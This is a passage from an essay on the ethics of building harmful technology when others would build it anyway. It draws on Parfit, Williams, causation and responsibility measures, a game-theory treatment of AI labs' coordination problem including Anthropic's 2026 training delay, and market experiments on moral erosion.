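Let *q* be 97%, the chance that at least one of the ten independent teams in the earlier example succeeds. If *H* is 10,000 units, *h* is 1,000 and the delay is half a year, refusing averts

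300 + 485 − 0.97*W* = 785 − 0.97*W*.

So refusing averts harm unless the rival's version does about 809 units more. If replacement is less certain, the rival has to be much worse before refusing does more harm than good:

| Chance of replacement | Harm averted if the rival's version is no worse | Extra harm at which refusing stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,250 | 10,500 |
| 80% | 2,400 | 3,000 |
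| 97% | 785 | 809 |
| 100% | 500 | 500 |

Even when someone else is certain to build the technology, a designer who refuses spares people half a year of harm if the replacement takes half a year longer. Refusing makes no difference only if the other person would build it just as soon and just as badly.

The delay is usually the easiest part to estimate. Someone who turns down a job can find out how long the employer takes to fill a position, and a founder can look at what rivals have announced. For the person who turns down the job, the chance of replacement is the chance that the employer finds somebody else who is good enough, which is often close to 100%. For the founder, it is the chance that another company builds the product, which is harder to judge because rivals may all depend on the same funders or suppliers.

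A company can measure a product's yearly harm once people are using it, as Facebook's researchers tried to do, but before then it has to guess. The total harm is harder to estimate because it depends on how long the technology lasts and what governments do about it. The extra harm from a rival's version is the least certain, because the designer has to predict the effects of a product nobody has built and has an obvious interest in thinking they would be terrible.

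The benefit of the delay also depends on when the harm ends. The calculation assumes that the harm ends on the same date either way, for example because regulators step in. If the technology will do harm for ten years whenever it starts, waiting only moves the harm to a later date. Refusing then averts 300 − 0.97*W* units of harm, so it increases the total if a rival does 310 units more harm.

Glover's spirals would change the chance of replacement. If a public refusal discouraged a few others and lowered that chance from 97% to 95%, the refusal would avert 975 units of harm instead of 785, assuming the rival's version is no worse. A small influence on other people is therefore worth having when the total harm is large.

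### Credit disappears along with blame

Designers who use the replacement argument to disown the harms of a technology should apply it to the benefits too. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that you can save either one person's life or another person's arm. If you don't save the life, somebody else certainly will, but nobody else can save the arm. Parfit thinks you should save the arm, because rescuing the first person would leave nobody better off than they would have been anyway.

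Suppose the technology in the calculation does 10,000 units of good instead of harm. If a rival's version would be just as good, the designer who builds it adds only 785 units, less than 8% of the total. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to bring abundance and new cures, but on their own view of history, most of this would come without them. They can claim credit only for what arrives sooner. They might well be content with that, since their stated aim is to speed things up. But if they bring full automation forward by a year, they are also responsible for a year of unemployment for people who would otherwise have had jobs.

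We ordinarily praise a rescuer even if somebody else was about to jump in. Parfit accepts that people talk about benefits this way, and objects only to reasoning this way when deciding what to do. A designer can count in the ordinary way or in Parfit's, but can't take credit for benefits somebody else would have produced while disclaiming harms somebody else would have caused.

### Acts that do harm together

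Parfit's way of counting seems to give the wrong answer in cases of overdetermination, such as when two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made the victim worse off, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. In 1984 Parfit proposed that an act which harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

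This fits competing social networks rather well. Suppose several of them send notifications at night, and teenagers who stopped getting them from one network would stay up with another. Each company can say that its own notifications make no difference, but if all the companies stopped, the teenagers would get more sleep. It fits less well when a rival never builds anything because the designer got there first. The rival's plan was never carried out, so there is no second harmful act to group with the designer's.

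Parfit later gave up this solution. In a draft paper, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of sets of acts. He now said that the gunmen acted wrongly together, but that the blame each deserves depends on what he intended and had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, each deserves blame for attempted murder. If they had agreed to shoot together, each did wrong in agreeing, because the other would not have fired without the agreement. If each simply knew the other was about to fire, we have to ask why he fired as well.

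(Not everybody thinks he needed to retreat. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* defends the idea that an act can be wrong as one of a set, without treating mere participation as bad in itself.)

On Parfit's later view, the replacement argument excuses only designers who had good reason to believe it when they acted. It doesn't excuse a company that launches a harmful feature and learns years later, perhaps in court, that a competitor had the same feature ready. That company is like the gunman who didn't know about the other gunman. Parfit also thought that each person should stop if there is a slight chance that enough others will stop and they would lose nothing by stopping. Companies usually lose something by stopping alone, which is why Meta tied some of its promises to what its rivals do.

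### Joining in order to build it better

If the rival's version would be bad enough, the calculation favours building the technology yourself. Wiener took this argument seriously. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* quotes his warning that scientists who suppressed the new field would leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He evidently did not think this obliged him to take every job, since he turned down the company that wanted his help.

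Designers who join for this reason need enough power to make the product better. Facebook's researchers found less harmful ways to rank posts but could not launch them without Zuckerberg's approval. Designers also need to be right about the competition. If two companies each build a product because they believe the other would build a worse one, at least one is mistaken.

Williams gave the best-known example of someone who has good reason to expect a worse replacement. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor and he can't find work. His wife supports the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research. The older chemist replies that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples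 and will probably push the work along faster.

If George refuses the job, someone else is certain to take it with hardly any delay, and that person would do more harm than George would. Refusing therefore makes things worse for the world and for George's family. Utilitarians, the consequentialists who want people to be as well off as possible overall, should find it obvious that he ought to take the job. Williams thought many people would doubt that this answer was right, let alone obvious.

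Williams explained this doubt by the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. Consequentialists have to reject that idea, because on their view George is as responsible for harm he knowingly fails to prevent as for harm he does himself. Williams objected that this ignores the other chemist, who has his own aims and makes his own decision. In a second example, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but will free nineteen if a visitor called Jim kills one. Williams says that if Jim refused and the captain told him, "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, "like most who use that phrase".

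### Integrity and self-indulgence

George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is. Williams argued that George would lose his integrity if he had to set that opposition aside whenever another person's plans changed which choice would have the best consequences.

Glover replies that other people may suffer so that George can keep his hands clean. He takes the idea behind such refusals from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover thinks that people who put this idea first can become possessive about their own virtue. He also doubts that moral feelings deserve so much trust. Someone who has lost their faith may still feel guilty for staying in bed on a Sunday, but they can ignore the feeling without losing their integrity.

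In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams answers that the charge of self-indulgence applies only to people with a certain motive. George is self-indulgent if he refuses because he enjoys seeing himself as a man of principle, but not if he refuses because he hates chemical weapons, since he is then thinking about the weapons and their victims. A utilitarian who neglects a friend to feel like a benefactor of humanity is self-indulgent too. A person who says "not through me" could have either motive.

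That seems right, but a refusal can be sincere and still be a mistake. Glover can admire George's character and say that he chose wrongly. Williams doubts that we can easily separate our judgement of George's character from our judgement of his choice. If we are glad that some people could never bring themselves to make nerve gas, we can't also expect them to make it whenever the calculation favours it.

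Some readers take a stricter lesson from Williams than he drew. Ware (2018), in *A Tech Blame Game*, applies Williams's argument to people in technology and concludes that they must not contribute to something wrong, even if someone else would take their place. But Williams allowed that Jim should perhaps shoot the prisoner, and he objected mainly to the view that the answer is obvious.

There are many positions between these two. Suppose that a designer counts harm they do themselves as *k* times as bad as harm done by others. A strict consequentialist sets *k* at 1, while Williams would probably have disliked putting a number on integrity. Jim should refuse only if *k* is above 20, since he has to weigh one killing of his own against twenty by the soldiers. In the calculation with a 97% chance of replacement, a designer who sets *k* at 2 should refuse unless the rival would do about 11,100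 units of extra harm, instead of 809. A modest preference for not doing harm oneself therefore defeats most versions of "I'll do it less badly", but it doesn't justify Jim in letting twenty people die.

### Rules that hold whatever others do

An absolute rule against an act is like an infinite *k*, because no rival could be bad enough to justify breaking it. Glover is wary of such rules because a list of them that covered every misuse of the replacement argument would be very long, and he sees no good principle for deciding what goes on it. With enough absolute rules, people might also face situations where every option breaks one.

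A short list of rules may still be useful to designers, because a rule saves them from guessing how bad a rival would be, which is the part of the calculation they can most easily bias in their own favour. The case for a rule is strongest when harm is the purpose of the work, as with nerve gas or torture equipment. It is also strong when the act itself wrongs somebody, as when an engineer fakes a safety test or designs a payment page to trick people into subscribing. That engineer has still deceived the customers, even if a colleague was willing to do the same. A rule could also forbid companies from hiding a serious danger that their own research has found.

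Rules like these would not cover most automation or most ranked feeds. A rule against building anything that replaces workers would have banned the tractor and the washing machine. The harm from these technologies is usually a side effect that depends on their form and terms of use, so designers have to weigh it against the benefits. Designers might reasonably accept a rule against lying to users about a feed while disagreeing about how the feed should be ranked.

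When a government enforces a rule on everybody, it also changes the facts the replacement argument relies on. A treaty that took effect in 1997 bans nearly every country from developing chemical weapons. A chemist who refuses that work today is much less likely to have a replacement than George was.

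## Responsibility when many builders are each replaceable

Suppose ten companies launch the same harmful feed in the same week, and any one of them would be enough to cause the harm. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have caused it anyway. If that excuses one company, it excuses all ten, and then nobody is responsible for a harm that ten companies knowingly caused.

Fischer and Ravizza show why this is hard to accept with "Joint Assassins", a case much like Parfit's two gunmen. Charlie and Betty, unaware of each other, shoot the president at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed her. By the companies' reasoning, neither would be even partly responsible for her death. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that each assassin is at least partly, and perhaps fully, responsible, though not solely responsible.

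Their test, which ignores backups that never acted, doesn't give this result, because Betty did fire. They say in a footnote that they did not design the test for such cases, and that we may have to set Betty's shot aside when we judge Charlie. But then we need a reason to ignore Betty's bullet and not the missile that was already heading for Washington when Joan deflected it. A natural answer is that Charlie's shot could have killed the president without Betty's, while Joan's weapon could not have bombed a city by itself.

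Sometimes no single person does enough to cause the harm. Mattias Gunnemyr and Caroline Torpe Touborg give an example in *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, an article in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2023). Ann, Beth and Claire keep boats on a lake with a fragile ecosystem. They know their cheap paint may destroy it, but none of them cares enough to switch to a safer paint. The lake dies. It could have survived the paint from one boat but not two, so no owner could have saved it by switching alone. Ann admits she should not have used the paint, but she says her own lack of care made no difference, given that Beth and Claire didn't care either.

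Gunnemyr and Touborg reply that Ann treats the other two owners as fixed facts, like the depth of the lake, and only herself as someone who could have acted differently. Beth's defence does the same to Ann. Either defence can sound reasonable alone, but nobody can accept both, because Ann has a choice in one and is a fixed fact in the other. Gunnemyr and Touborg think people should assign blame from a single point of view that everyone involved could share. From that point of view, all three owners could have cared enough, and each is to blame for the collapse.

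Treating all three as fixed would also be consistent, and is sometimes sensible. Someone asking whether the paint manufacturer was to blame might take the owners' habits for granted. Similarly, a regulator drafting a rule can assume that companies will chase profits. But a company asked to defend its own conduct can't treat that conduct as fixed.

### What makes each builder a cause

Courts have long faced the same problem, for example when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Under the usual legal test, a defendant's act caused the damage only if the damage would not have happened without it, so neither fire counts as a cause.

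The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. He called it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It works like this:

1. Take the conditions that actually held, and find a set of them that was enough to produce the outcome.
2. Remove the act in question from that set.
3. If the remaining conditions are no longer enough, the act was a cause.

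In Charlie's case, the set might include his shot, his good aim and the president's position on the stage, but not Betty's shot. The rest of that set would not have killed anyone without his shot, so he was a cause. Betty was also a cause, because another set includes her shot instead of his. In the lake case, Ann's and Beth's paint was enough together but not separately, so both women were causes, and so was Claire. Each of the ten companies with the harmful feed also passes the test.

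A launch that never happened can't be part of a set of actual conditions, so rivals that only planned to launch a feed make no difference, as under Fischer and Ravizza's test.

The test therefore removes one reason to think that replaceable builders can't be responsible. It doesn't show that they are to blame, because a great many things pass it. The company that made Charlie's rifle was a cause of the president's death, and so was whoever invited her to speak. The test also gives only a yes or a no, so someone who casts one of eleven unanimous votes gets the same result as someone whose vote decided the election.

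### Degrees of responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to measure the difference. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of changes needed to make that person pivotal. Someone who is already pivotal has a degree of 1, and someone who did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

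Suppose a candidate wins 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five voters had switched to the opponent, the score would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed the result by switching too. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the real score had been 6–5, each voter on the winning side would have had a degree of 1.

By the same reasoning, if *n* companies build something that any one of them could have built alone, *n* − 1 of them have to drop out before the last one is pivotal, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/*n*. More generally, if *n* people act and *m* would have been enough, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/(*n* − *m* + 1).

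| Case | How many acted | How many were enough | Degree for each | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 vote | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 11–0 vote | 11 | 6 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Three boat owners | 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Ten companies, each sufficient | 10 | 1 | 1/10 | 1 |

The last column shows that these degrees are not shares of a fixed total. They also don't measure the size of anyone's contribution. In an example from Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If voters may split their votes, the small voter has a degree of 1/2, because a single change, the large voter splitting 500–500, would make the small voter's vote decisive.

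When rivals only stood ready to build a technology, its builder's degree of responsibility depends on which imaginary situations we allow. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1 if we may imagine that she doesn't throw and Billy's rock still misses. But Billy has perfect aim, so this may be unreasonable to imagine. If we rule it out, the bottle's breaking depends on Suzy's throw only after we make one change, supposing that Billy never threw, and her degree falls to 1/2.

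A company that launches a feed while nine rivals stand ready is in a similar position. If we can imagine the rivals not launching even when the company holds back, its degree of responsibility is 1. Otherwise, we have to remove all nine rivals first, and its degree is 1/10. The formula doesn't determine which is right. But a rock in the air is much more certain to land than a business plan is to be carried out, since the plan may fail for lack of money or because a manager changes their mind. Unless the rivals were practically certain to launch, it seems reasonable to imagine that they didn't, which makes the company's degree 1.

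Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what a person believed when they acted. It is the average of the degrees of responsibility the person might have, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one of them has live bullets but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if they all thought each marksman was equally likely to have the live bullets, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

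Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that it will launch alone or at the same time as three rivals. Its degree of blame is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.625.

A builder that never checked whether the feed was harmful might have a degree of blame of 0, judged by its actual beliefs. Chockler and Halpern therefore also allow blame to be calculated from what somebody should have believed. In their example, a lawyer argues for judging a doctor this way after the doctor prescribed a drug without checking for a well-known risk.

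### Why blame need not shrink with numbers

If moral blame followed this formula, a company with nine competitors could reduce its blame from 1/10 to 1/100 by persuading ninety more companies to copy it. What it did, knew and wanted would be the same, and its users would be no better off. Similarly, Charlie's blame for murder isn't halved because a stranger fired at the same time.

Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives people had, both of which seem necessary for moral judgement. Someone can cause harm without being blameworthy, as Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) also point out in a study of how people judge members of a group. For example, a marksman who shoots and kills someone can have acted reasonably if the victim would otherwise have endangered the marksman's colleagues.

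A victim should get full compensation only once, so the Los Angeles jury had good reason to divide the damages between Meta and YouTube. Sometimes the harm itself can be divided, as when each of Glover's bandits takes one bean from every plate. But when each company alone was enough to cause the harm, one company's blame doesn't reduce the blame the others deserve.

The formula is better at measuring how robust an outcome is. Chockler and Halpern note that engineers can use it to check how well a system tolerates failures. If three components each have a degree of responsibility of 1/3, the system can survive the loss of any two. Similarly, a technology whose ten builders each have a degree of 1/10 can survive nine refusals. A low degree therefore indicates a robust outcome, which is roughly what people mean when they call a technology inevitable. The degree also shows how many others would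 have had to join a designer to prevent the outcome.

### Many hands inside a company

The people at each company are often replaceable too, and they usually work on different parts of the product. The Therac-25 was an early example of this problem of many hands. Noorman gives a more recent one, the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in late 2018 and early 2019. Investigators identified design faults, human errors, a lack of training and problems with the organisation's culture. Noorman adds that this doesn't mean nobody was responsible, since many of the people involved could have acted differently.

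In *Computing and Accountability* (1994), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. Another is that people treat bugs as a natural part of software, so nobody has to answer for a particular bug. People also blame the computer, as when a clerk tells a customer that the system made a mistake. Finally, software companies insist on owning their programs but refuse liability for what the programs do, often in the licence users must accept.

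The excuse about bugs is a small version of the argument from inevitability. Any large program will probably contain some errors, but that doesn't mean it had to contain this one, or that the testers had to miss it. Blaming the computer is a little like the efficiency claim, since it treats the result of somebody's decisions as the machine's own doing.

Nissenbaum's barriers explain why people often fail to find anyone responsible, but they don't show that nobody is. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that too many people are responsible for the harm an AI system does, and that the difficulty is dealing with them all in practice. Many philosophers fear the opposite, a "responsibility gap" in which nobody is responsible for the harm because nobody could control or foresee it.

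This view depends on a kind of responsibility that Kiener calls strict moral answerability. People are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener borrows Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child without being at fault. It would be callous for the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck and drive on. The parents can ask what happened, and the driver owes them an answer, even if it is only a short explanation and an apology.

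Now suppose software was driving the lorry. The engineers who wrote the software, the team that tested it, the officials who checked it against safety standards and the designers of its warning display may all have contributed to the accident, and all had some duty to prevent accidents. On Kiener's view, each could owe the parents an answer.

Other philosophers disagree about the lorry driver. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and a blameless accident doesn't. This objection doesn't help designers much, because the decision to launch a feed with certain weights reflects somebody's judgement.

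Kiener's account also explains why "somebody else would have built it" is an unsatisfying reply to people who were harmed. Answering for an act means saying what good you saw in it. Even if refusing would have been useless because a rival planned to build the same thing, a builder who gives this reply still hasn't said what was good about going ahead.

When forty people share responsibility for a feature, each may wait for the others to act. A company can reduce this danger by naming one person who has to approve the feature and answer for it. The others would remain responsible, but users would know whom to ask.

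In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that computing professionals should take responsibility for harm caused by the systems they develop, even when they are not to blame, because they have a special connection with those systems. Goetze warns that as long as people are unsure who is responsible, professionals can accept praise for their inventions and deflect demands to repair the harm.

### Inevitable for each and avoidable for all

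Companies can influence one another's choices, which we have so far treated as fixed. An outcome that none of them can prevent alone may be easy for them to prevent together.

Suppose companies A and B are each deciding whether to build a risky technology. The invented numbers in the table show how good each result would be for A and for B, with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
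| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. So A does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both build and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading AI companies as facing one.

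Each company can correctly predict that the other will build, so the technology is inevitable from either one's position. But together they could have prevented it. *Quantified degrees of group responsibility* (Yazdanpanah and Dastani, 2016) proposes a formal measure on which a group is responsible for an outcome to the extent that its members together have the potential to prevent it. A and B have that potential only as a pair.

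Now suppose an agreement imposes a penalty of 2 on a company that builds alone, so that it gets 2 instead of 4. If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, since it gets 3 instead of 2. Joint restraint is now stable, because neither company gains by breaking the agreement alone.

The penalty doesn't guarantee restraint, though. If A expects B to build, A still does better by building, because 1 is more than 0. Let *p* be the chance that B holds back. A does better by holding back if

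3*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is more than 1/2. So the companies also need some reason to trust each other. If the penalty applied to every builder, even when both built, then building alongside B would give A −1. Holding back would be better whatever B did, and trust would no longer matter.

The penalty also has to be likely enough. If inspectors catch a lone builder with probability p, the builder's expected payoff is 4 − 2p, which is less than 3 only if p is above 1/2. A treaty that nobody can check may therefore change nothing, even if its penalties look adequate.

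Two companies that face the same choice repeatedly may both hold back even without a penalty. Suppose each holds back until the other builds, and then builds in every later round. A company that breaks the agreement gains 1 point now but loses 2 points in each later round. If the chance of another round is always *d*, the expected loss is 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than 1 when *d* is above 1/3. This might work for features that companies update every month. It is less promising for a technology that gives the first company to build it a permanent lead, since there may be no later round that matters.

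Larger groups have more trouble keeping an agreement. If ten companies each have a 95% chance of keeping it, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten keep it is only about 60%. That is a serious problem if one builder is enough to cause the harm, but less serious if the harm grows with the number of builders.

Some such agreements are harmful. Two shops that would both like to keep prices high are in the same position as A and B, except that they are deciding whether to cut prices instead of whether to build. Their customers are better off if the shops fail to cooperate, which is why competition law forbids most agreements of this kind. The table shows only what the companies want. To decide whether they should hold back, we also have to consider the effects on everyone else, which is a reason to have a public authority make the rule.

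### Who should try to organise one

If a company builds a technology because its rival will, it may have some excuse for building it, but it needs a separate excuse for never having tried to reach an agreement with that rival. The philosopher Virginia Held made a similar point in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). If bystanders could save a man trapped under rubble only by working together, none of them is to blame for failing to save him alone, but they may be to blame for not organising themselves into a group that could.

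The builders are obvious candidates for this duty because they create the risk, usually know the most about it, and know who their competitors are. They can also help by offering to hold back if their competitors do, and to let inspectors check. A company that makes this offer gives up nothing unless its rivals accept, so it is hard to see how competition could stop it from making one, though competition law may require it to go through a government. A company that instead lobbies against a common rule helps create the competitive pressure it later uses as an excuse.

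How much each party should do depends on what it can do. A market leader can pay for ways of checking compliance and can get others to join, while a small company may be able to do little more than support a rule publicly. Governments have a stronger duty than either, because only they can penalize a company that never agreed to the rule. If the builders are in several countries, the governments have to negotiate with one another and may face the same dilemma.

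Employees can also act together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Signing was a reasonable response to a dilemma that no employee could solve alone. But it was also easy, because the statement did not commit anyone to stop work if the effort failed.

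A company that seriously offers to show restraint if its rivals do the same, and is refused, has a better excuse than one that never tried. By refusing, its rivals made joint restraint impossible, so they deserve more of the criticism. But the offer has to be one the others could accept. A company that proposes to freeze everyone's progress just after it has taken the lead can expect them to refuse.

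### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

AI companies are a current example. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions.

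Amodei still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He had already written in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI could simply leave it to such states. This is a replacement argument, but he combined it with a call for companies to slow down. In November he also proposed laws that would bind Anthropic along with its competitors.

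Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on the world. In its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

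Lifland expects more from one of Amodei's legal proposals, which would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to develop its successors. The group estimates from its model that applying this rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Much of the difference arises because a waiting period slows the research itself. But a long wait is also harder for one company to impose on itself while its rivals carry on.

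Lifland argues that even this is not enough, because making the risks very small would take many years and the American lead over China is far shorter. International agreement would then probably be necessary, and Lifland criticises Amodei for saying little about it. Anthropic has elsewhere suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that this would require the leading companies to take part and to be able to show credibly that they had slowed down. The game with two companies would lead us to expect both conditions. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he doubted the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

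Outsiders can't settle that by reading essays. A six-week delay is better evidence of willingness than a statement, because Anthropic gives something up by waiting, and it may make rivals a little more confident that Anthropic would keep an agreement. But it doesn't bind those rivals. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made this complaint about earlier temporary slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

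Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, wants employees to leave AI companies and put pressure on them from outside. In his October open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he admits he used to tell himself that the dangers were remote and that others would find solutions in time. An AI company can usually replace one researcher who resigns but would struggle to replace several hundred at once, so his appeal is much stronger as a call to a group than as advice to one person. Employees who don't want to resign could use the same power by agreeing in advance on what would make them all stop work.

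## What talk of inevitability does to those who use it

When Bengio admitted that he used to count on other people to solve the problem in time, he was describing how a belief had affected him. The argument from inevitability could have a similar effect on people who use it, even if it were sound. They might do things they would otherwise refuse to do, or stop noticing choices they still have. Economists have tested the first possibility in experiments on the replacement argument. There is less evidence for the second, and most of it concerns language.

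### Mice, markets and repetition

In the best-known experiment, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech in 2013 offered people 10 euros to let the researchers kill a mouse. Participants had already watched a video of mice dying slowly in gas. Of those who decided alone, 45.9% took the money. In the market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72.2% of sellers accepted 10 euros or less at least once, and in a larger market 75.9% did. Falk and Szech concluded that markets lower people's moral standards.

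Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, objected that the people who decided alone had one chance to take the money, while the traders had ten. They ran a new experiment that varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the researchers would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table shows how many were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

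| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made no significant difference in either column, but the extra rounds made a large one. Part of this is arithmetic, since someone with a 20% chance of accepting in any one round has an 89% chance of accepting at least once in ten (1 − 0.8^10). But repetition seems to have changed behaviour too, because the share was still about 57% when the researchers used each person's median price instead of the lowest. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who made the generous choice in one round may have felt entitled to take the money in another. They claim only that these two experiments fail to show that markets erode morals, not that markets never do.

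The mouse experiment is also a poor test of the replacement argument, because when one buyer bargained with one seller, either could save the mouse by refusing.

### Trading when anyone could step in

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, built a market in which one person's refusal to trade changed nothing. It had five buyers and five sellers, and each trade cancelled a donation of €1.50 to UNICEF, enough for four doses of measles vaccine. The first trades earned the buyer and seller more than the donation was worth, but the last ones gave them only 20 cents to share.

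In the single-unit version, each person could trade only once, so anyone who held back reduced the number of possible trades. In the unrestricted version, each person could make all fifteen trades, so someone else could always take an offer that one trader refused. Traders in single-unit markets made 75.5% of the possible trades, and 16% attempted the 20-cent ones. In unrestricted markets, they made 99% of the trades, and 83% attempted the 20-cent ones. Only 9% of those same people were willing to cancel a donation for 20 cents when they decided alone.

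A third version also had fifteen possible trades, but nobody could make more than three. In that version, 32% attempted the least profitable trades, so the size of the market can't explain most of the difference.

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether a few unscrupulous people did most of the harm in the unrestricted markets. They put together groups of people who all valued the donations about as much as the typical participant did, and these groups still made 99.8% of the trades.

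The researchers then changed how many others participants expected to trade. Before the thirteenth trade, they showed some participants an earlier session in which most traders had been active at that point, and showed others a session in which nobody had been. The first group expected about seven others to try to trade, and the second fewer than four. Among those due to make the first offers, 70% of the first group tried to trade but only 44% of the second. Both groups traded under the same rules, so this is good evidence that people do more harm when they think somebody else would do it anyway.

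The traders had not convinced themselves that the trades were fine. Ziegler and colleagues asked them how most people in their session would judge someone who cancelled a donation to earn a euro. On average, they expected others to call it somewhat inappropriate, and those who had been in unrestricted markets gave no more lenient answers than the rest. One participant later wrote that the selfishness had "almost made me cry".

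### Norms and wording

A clear social norm may limit the excuse. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, say only that their data are consistent with this possibility. The 2017 working paper of the same title was more definite, reporting that people did not use the excuse when a norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to use it when there was no norm.

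This is hard to reconcile with the UNICEF experiment, where people recognised a norm and broke it. The norm may have been too weak, since the average trader called the act only "somewhat" inappropriate. If so, we would expect engineers to resist the excuse when a colleague wants to fake a safety test, which their profession clearly condemns. They might accept it more easily for autoplay, where there is no settled norm. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

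In these markets, people who thought they were replaceable were often right. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, a preliminary draft, come closer to testing the effect of talk alone. They asked 2,369 people in Germany to make choices, including one between a flight and a train from Munich to Paris. The flight was €25 cheaper and emitted 156 kg more carbon dioxide. Nobody travelled, but the researchers carried out one choice for one participant in five, either by paying them the money saved or by donating to a charity that cuts emissions.

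Some participants read only that seats were available and that both the plane and the train would run. Others also read that "if you don't take the flight, someone else might take it instead". The second group chose the flight 5.5 percentage points more often than people who read neither message. Reading only the facts made no significant difference. The excuse had a similar but less certain effect on the choice of a cheap T-shirt, and no clear effect on the choice of imported apples.

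A different excuse, that the seat might stay empty, increased how often people chose the flight by 12.1 points. Product teams use a similar excuse when someone argues that the engineers have already built a feature and not launching it would be a waste.

These effects are modest and come from an early draft. By chance, the group that read the replacement excuse had more supporters of a party that opposes climate policy. Danzer and Holzmann adjusted for this, but another study should repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

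### From the laboratory to the product team

None of these experiments recruited designers or tested the claim that a technology is inevitable. Participants in the UNICEF experiment were about 21 on average and earned roughly €20 in an anonymous session of less than two hours. Designers work under their own names for years, which might make the excuse less tempting, but they also have salaries to lose, which might make it more tempting. We therefore can't use the 83% to estimate how many engineers would build something they disapprove of.

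Participants also knew that each trade cancelled a donation, whereas designers can often believe that their product does more good than harm. The researchers had made sure that refusing was useless, but a designer who refuses can still delay a technology or change its form.

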